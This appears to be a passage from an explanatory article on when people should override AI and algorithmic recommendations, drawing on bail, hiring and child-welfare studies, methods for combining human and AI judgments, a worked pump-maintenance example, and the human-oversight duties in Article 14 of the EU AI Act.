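Fear of blame is harder to rule out. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation takes less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime.

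A judge who jails a defendant to protect her own reputation may know that he is low-risk. Her override is still wrong by the court's standard, but training her to predict better would not prevent it. By contrast, an override for a legitimate purpose that the algorithm leaves out may be right even if it makes the measured outcome worse.

### A calculation with 100 overrides

Overrides can be bad on average even if some of them are valuable. Suppose people override an AI 100 times on yes-or-no questions, so either the person or the AI is right each time. In 20 cases, the person has helpful private information and is right 80% of the time. In the other 80, the person has no such information and is right 15% of the time.

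| | Overrides | Person right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With useful private information | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Without it | 80 | 12 | 68 |
| Total | 100 | 28 | 72 |

Following the AI every time gives 72 correct decisions, compared with only 28 from accepting every override. An organisation that can't tell informed overrides from the rest should therefore forbid them all. But accepting only the 20 informed overrides would give 84 correct decisions, 16 from those overrides and 68 from following the AI in the other cases. That is 12 more than following the AI every time.

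The hiring and bail studies mostly measured something like the bottom row of this table, because they combined all of a person's overrides. The Allegheny study looked for cases where workers had better information than the program, which is closer to the top row. Kesavan and Kushwaha found that a product's stage of growth could partly separate good overrides from bad ones.

People may not know which row their override belongs in. The less accurate bail judges had private information too, such as a defendant having no telephone, but they misjudged how much it mattered. An override belongs in the top row only if the information is useful and the person interprets it correctly.

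In the example, each informed override gains 0.6 correct decisions on average, and each uninformed one loses 0.7. Accepting all 100 overrides would therefore beat following the AI only if at least 54 of them were informed. But an organisation that accepted all 20 informed overrides would still do very slightly better than the AI alone, even if it mistakenly accepted 17 of the uninformed ones.

If 20 of the 68 apparent errors in the second row served a legitimate, unmeasured goal that outweighed the error, 48 of the 100 overrides would be justified instead of 28. Following the AI would still be right slightly more often.

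### Old systems and newer AI

All five systems are old. Angelova and colleagues published their study in a journal in 2025, and the latest version of Agarwal and colleagues' paper is from August 2026, but the algorithms date from 2016 and 2019. None of the systems was a language model that could explain its answer or take in a new fact. The ChatBench data described earlier involve language models, though GPT-4o is no longer current either. In those data, people kept their own answers too often when they disagreed with GPT-4o.

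An uninformed override does more harm when the algorithm is better. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points system with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs, the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

In the constructed example, suppose a newer AI is right in 76 of the 80 uninformed cases instead of 68. The 20 informed overrides still gain 12 correct decisions if the AI still lacks the information behind them. But each uninformed override now loses 0.9 correct decisions on average, so 14 of them would wipe out the gain. If the newer AI could also use the private information, for example by reading the patient's history along with the X-ray, the 20 informed overrides could lose their advantage.

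## What should replace the confidence comparison?

Comparing confidence can't separate informed overrides from uninformed ones, because a person or an AI can be as sure of a useless fact as of a useful one. Researchers have proposed several replacements, which differ mainly in how they handle information that only the person has.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Send each case to either the person or the AI | Past cases that show where each is right | The person's advantage comes from something the system can't see |
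| Combine both answers with a formula | The person's answer on every case, and her past error rates | Both answers come from the same evidence |
| Add the person's extra information to the prediction | A question that brings out this information | She misjudges how much it matters |
| Show the person what the AI used | Inputs that people can understand | She sees what the AI lacks but can't use it well |

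### Sending the case to the person or the AI

In deferral, a system hands some cases to a person and decides the others itself. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, credit the founding work on learning to defer to Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), and the best possible rule to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). If all mistakes are equally bad, the rule is to hand over the case when

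person's chance of being right on cases with these inputs > AI's probability for its preferred answer.

If the AI is 70% sure and the person is right about 80% of similar cases, the system gives her the case. This resembles the confidence-gap rule but uses her record on similar cases instead of her stated confidence, so she gains nothing by claiming to be 99% sure. Online platforms use a version of this to moderate content. A model removes posts that clearly break the rules, and people who understand the cultural context decide the ambiguous ones.

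The system has to choose before the person looks at the case, using only the AI's inputs. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on a certain kind of case. In 30% of these cases, the person finds decisive evidence that the AI lacks and is right 95% of the time. In the others, she is right 65% of the time. Her average is 74%, so the system never hands her these cases. If it could predict when she would find the evidence, it would hand over those cases and be right 84.5% of the time.

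Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this loss is unavoidable in general. When a person relies on information the system can't observe, the system can only use her average accuracy over everything she might find. The system matches the ideal rule only if her accuracy is always above or always below the AI's confidence, whatever she finds. Their proof assumes that the person and the AI are both calibrated and that the system doesn't have to learn from limited data, so real systems face further difficulties.

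Even without hidden information, deferral becomes harder as the person's expertise becomes more detailed, because the system needs an equally detailed model of which cases she gets right. A complete model might make her unnecessary. The test by Alur and colleagues can find groups of cases where people's judgment adds information, but it can't predict what someone will notice in the next case. Deferral also removes the one safe exception in Peng and colleagues' theorem, because a person can't correct an obvious mistake in a case she never sees.

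Deferral can still be a good policy when people's private information is less important. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. People gave the AI too little weight mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was.

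### Combining the two answers

A system can also ask the person about every case and combine her answer with the AI's. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, do this with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a person gives each answer when each possible answer is true. If the person answers *i*, the combined probability of answer *j* is proportional to

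(how often she answers *i* when *j* is true) × (AI's calibrated probability of *j*).

When there are only two possible answers, this is the odds formula from the doctor's case, with the likelihood ratio calculated from the person's record. Suppose a doctor working alone calls 80% of ill patients ill, but also 10% of healthy ones. Her answer "ill" then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability of illness from the AI's 10% to 47%.

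Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of pictures that people had labelled online. In one case, the person called a bear a dog. The classifier gave "bear" a probability of 86%, which calibration lowered to 78%. The person's answer lowered it further to 74%, so the combined answer was still correct. On both sets, the method made fewer errors than the people or the classifier alone.

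| Pictures | People's errors | Classifier's errors | Combined errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, 10 categories | 4.6% | 6.1% | 2.9% |
| Distorted pictures, 16 categories | 10.0% | 11.1% | 6.6% |

As few as ten pictures with known answers were enough to estimate the method's settings well. The method does not use people's stated confidence, because many people judge their own confidence badly and asking for it takes time. But the doctor's "ill" then gets a ratio of 8 whether she has found a clear sign or has only a vague suspicion. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that combining answers in this way generally loses some of what the person knows.

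The formula also assumes that the person's answer and the AI's probabilities are independent given the truth. Kerrigan and colleagues doubted that this would ever hold exactly, but the dependence in their two sets of pictures seemed fairly weak. When the dependence is strong, the formula counts the shared evidence twice. In the extreme case, an AI already draws every possible conclusion from a picture, so a person who has seen only that picture has nothing to add. The formula would still adjust the AI's probabilities to fit her answer, which would make them worse.

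Nalisnick and colleagues looked for this effect by varying how well a classifier was calibrated and combining it with people's answers on the distorted pictures. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination. They also used pictures of skin lesions, with other programs standing in for people. There, the best-calibrated classifier gave the best combination when the simulated person knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, but not when the simulated person also saw the picture, which is closer to a real doctor's situation.

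Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that combining human and AI judgments suits people with private information better than deferring to one or the other. But a person still has to judge every case, preferably before seeing the AI's answer, so combining saves no work.

The extra work can improve accuracy. *Predicting Pediatric Surgical Durations* (2016) compared ways to forecast how long operations on children would take. Averaged over all procedures, models using electronic records were about as accurate as the experts' predictions. Models that also used the surgeons' input did significantly better than every other method.

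### Asking only for what the AI lacks

A person's forecast mixes her private information with her reading of the facts the AI already has. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes instead asking her how much the algorithm should change its forecast because of information it doesn't use, and calls her answer the private information adjustment.

Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a shop will sell 1,000 umbrellas next month, and the manager knows that a festival is coming to town. If she forecasts sales of 1,150, the algorithm can't determine whether the extra 150 reflects the festival or a different reading of past sales. If she instead says "add 200 for the festival", the algorithm receives her estimate of the festival's effect separately from her reading of past sales.

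An example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose events like the festival, which only the manager knows about, typically raise or lower sales by 100 umbrellas, and the algorithm makes no other errors. The manager's reading of past sales is typically off by 100 umbrellas, and her estimate of an event's effect by 50. The algorithm gives her input the best possible weight.

| What the algorithm receives | Typical remaining error |
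|---|---|
| Nothing from the manager | 100 |
| The manager's own forecast | 75 |
| The manager's adjustment for events | 45 |

Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the advantage of asking for an adjustment comes from random error. The advantage grows when people use public information less consistently and shrinks when they use their private information less consistently. If a forecaster is perfectly consistent, the two questions work equally well. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

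An adjustment is useful only if the person can tell how large it should be. The less accurate bail judges, for example, would probably have asked for a large adjustment because a defendant had no telephone. An algorithm with a record of past adjustments and their outcomes could learn to give such adjustments less weight.

A person can also contribute private information without explaining it. Stensrud and colleagues propose recording the decision she intends to make and using it as an input to the rule that makes the final decision. They call the best such rule "superoptimal". According to *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024), they proved that this rule is the same as the ordinary best rule if the records contain everything relevant, and outperforms it otherwise.

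For example, take 100 patients with identical records, 40 of whom the doctor intends to treat. Treatment raises the recovery rate of those 40 from 30% to 60%, but lowers the rate of the other 60 from 80% to 70%. Under a rule based only on the records, everyone gets the same decision. If all 100 are treated, 66 will recover; if none are, 60 will. A rule that also uses the doctor's intention can limit treatment to the 40, and 72 will recover.

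In this group, the rule recommends whatever the doctor intends to do. If another group's records showed that treatment also helps the patients she intends to leave untreated, the rule would recommend treating everyone. Her intention is evidence about the patient even when her decision would be wrong.

These recovery rates are hard to learn. In ordinary records, doctors treated the patients they intended to treat, so nobody knows how those patients would have done without treatment. One solution is a trial that records each doctor's intention and then assigns treatment at random. Repeated decisions are even harder, as *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) explains. A doctor's intention next month may depend on what the rule decides this month, and past records may not show what she would have intended after a different decision.

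### Showing people what the AI used

Often the person makes the final decision, and the organisation can only change what she sees. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) identifies a habit that makes overrides worse, called naïve advice weighting. People average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and use the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

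Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 and a merchant predicts 140, so she settles on the average, 120. If the whole difference comes from a local event that the algorithm has no data on, she should have stayed at 140. If it comes from her misreading sales figures that the algorithm also used, she should have accepted 100. Either way, averaging put her 20 units off.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found this habit of averaging when people predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and estimated that it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, although they still couldn't see how it used them. In a third, encouraging people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information reduced error by 34%.

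In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) found that telling people which information a model used did not make their predictions more accurate. The researchers had a practical reason to expect it would, because child-welfare call workers in Allegheny County had told interviewers they were unsure what information their program used. In the experiment, 664 people predicted house prices in an unnamed US town. Participants saw the model's prediction and eight facts about each house, some of which the model did not use. They practised on 12 houses, learning the true price each time, and then predicted the prices of 12 more without feedback.

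Participants who were prompted about the model's missing facts during each prediction were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment, but they were no more accurate. Less experienced participants became less accurate if they learned during practice that the model lacked some information but were not later reminded which facts were missing. Such reminders reduced this harm.

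The results may differ because Holstein's participants already beat the model without any prompts and so had less to gain. They also had to work out how much a missing fact was worth in dollars, and being told that a fact is missing doesn't help with that. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) similarly argues that an algorithm that tells people which information to use has to consider how well they can use it as well as how informative it is.

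*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that picks out a few facts about each case, such as the most unusual lines in a job application, and leaves the judgment to a person instead of giving a prediction. She can check these facts and combine them with her own knowledge. She is also less likely to double count, because she can see whether she has already considered a fact.

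The best facts to highlight depend on how people interpret the selection. Someone who knows how the algorithm chooses facts can learn from what it leaves out, while a naive reader guesses the missing facts as best she can. Guo and Spiess show that highlighting designed for informed readers can be hard to compute and can work very badly for naive ones. They recommend designing for naive readers, which is simpler and usually still helps informed ones.

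They simulated this with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced the loss by more than half, compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because some facts are misleading about a particular home. But the simulated readers were mathematical models with the statistical relationships between the facts built in, so the simulation doesn't show how well real people would do, or how they would use private information.

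### Questions for a single case

A person who faces a disagreement today may have none of these systems. She can still go through the main considerations herself:

1. What do I know about this case?
2. Could the model have seen it, or something closely related to it?
3. How strongly does it favour one answer over the other?
4. Is this case unlike the ones the model learned from?
5. What would each mistake cost?
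6. Can I check, or ask again, before I decide?

In a hypothetical example, a model gives a factory pump a 5% chance of failing in the next month and recommends leaving it alone, but the technician who looks after the pump is worried.

She knows the pump started making a grinding noise this week. She also knows it is old, but the model already has its age, so that adds nothing. If she had only a bad feeling, she would need some record of how often such feelings had been right before giving it much weight.

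The model has no sound data, but it has readings from a vibration sensor, and a worn bearing can cause both noise and vibration. Its 5% figure may therefore already reflect part of what she would learn from the noise.

In the factory's maintenance log, technicians had reported the noise before 50% of failures but in only 2.5% of the months when a pump kept running, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. To account for the vibration readings, she looks only at pumps that the model had given about a 5% chance of failure. Among these, the noise came before 40% of failures and in 5% of the other months, which lowers the ratio to 8.

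The case is also unlike the model's past cases, because the factory has just started pumping a thicker liquid. Before considering the noise, she thinks there is a 20% chance that this has raised the pump's risk of failure to 20%. Otherwise, the model's 5% is right. The risk is then

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

Those are odds of about 0.087 to 1. Multiplying by 8 for the noise gives 0.70 to 1, a 41% chance of failure. This assumes the noise means the same thing with the new liquid. If the neighbouring pumps have started grinding too, the liquid may be making healthy pumps noisy, and she should use a ratio much lower than 8.

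Replacing the bearing now would cost $4,000 and prevent a $40,000 breakdown, so it is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10%. She should override the model's recommendation, even though she agrees that the pump will probably last the month. Under the confidence-gap rule, she would have left the pump alone, because the model was 95% sure it would keep running and she was never more than 41% sure it would fail.

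Her estimates don't have to be precise. Once she has allowed for the new liquid, any ratio above about 1.3 justifies replacing the bearing. If the model had used audio data, however, its 5% would already reflect the noise. Allowing for the liquid would raise that only to 8%, and she should leave the pump running.

She may be able to do better by checking first. Suppose a $500 inspection would detect 95% of the pumps that are about to fail and wrongly flag 5% of the others. If she replaces the bearing only when the inspection finds a problem, the expected cost is about $3,000, including the inspection and the breakdowns it misses, which is $1,000 less than replacing the bearing immediately. If the inspection cost more than about $1,500, she should replace the bearing without it. If the AI is a language model, she could also describe the noise to it and ask again, which costs almost nothing.

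### What the organisation should record

The technician could estimate a ratio of 8 because her colleagues had written down when they heard the noise. An organisation can collect such evidence by asking people to record their reason for each override, whether the AI had that information, and what they thought before they saw its answer. It also needs to record the outcome. If it keeps the same records when people follow the AI, it can also find cases where they knew something useful but didn't act on it.

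Reviewing the outcomes of overrides by type of reason will often be more informative than reviewing them by person. If someone was right in seven of ten overrides, her true success rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 93%. With 70 right out of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 79%. Few people will override that often, but a department may have 100 overrides for the same type of reason.

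Some overrides make it hard to tell whether the human or the AI was right. If a technician replaces a pump bearing against the AI's advice, nobody can see whether the pump would have failed, but an engineer can examine the old bearing for wear. When loan officers want to refuse loans that the AI recommends, a lender that can afford the losses could approve a small random share of them to see whether they are repaid.

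Liu and colleagues argue that organisations should judge these systems by their effect on decisions and outcomes, not just by their predictive accuracy. They mention a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored its suggestions. Even an accurate tool can't help jobseekers much if nobody acts on it.

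The organisation can then widen or narrow people's permission to override as the record grows. It might let technicians act freely on a grinding noise, but require a second opinion for reasons that have usually been wrong. Allegheny County used a similar rule when it required a supervisor's approval to drop the highest-scoring reports. Permission should also change when the AI changes, for example if the factory retrains the model on sound from its pumps. This approach follows from the evidence on overrides, but the hiring, bail and child-welfare studies did not test it.

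EU law will limit how far an organisation can narrow this permission. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

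These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems: 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 protects the ability to override, but it doesn't require overrides to be accurate or specify when people should make them. An employer could probably still ask for a written reason or a second opinion. But a complete ban on overriding a high-risk system would be hard to reconcile with the Article, even if the employer's records showed that most overrides were mistakes.
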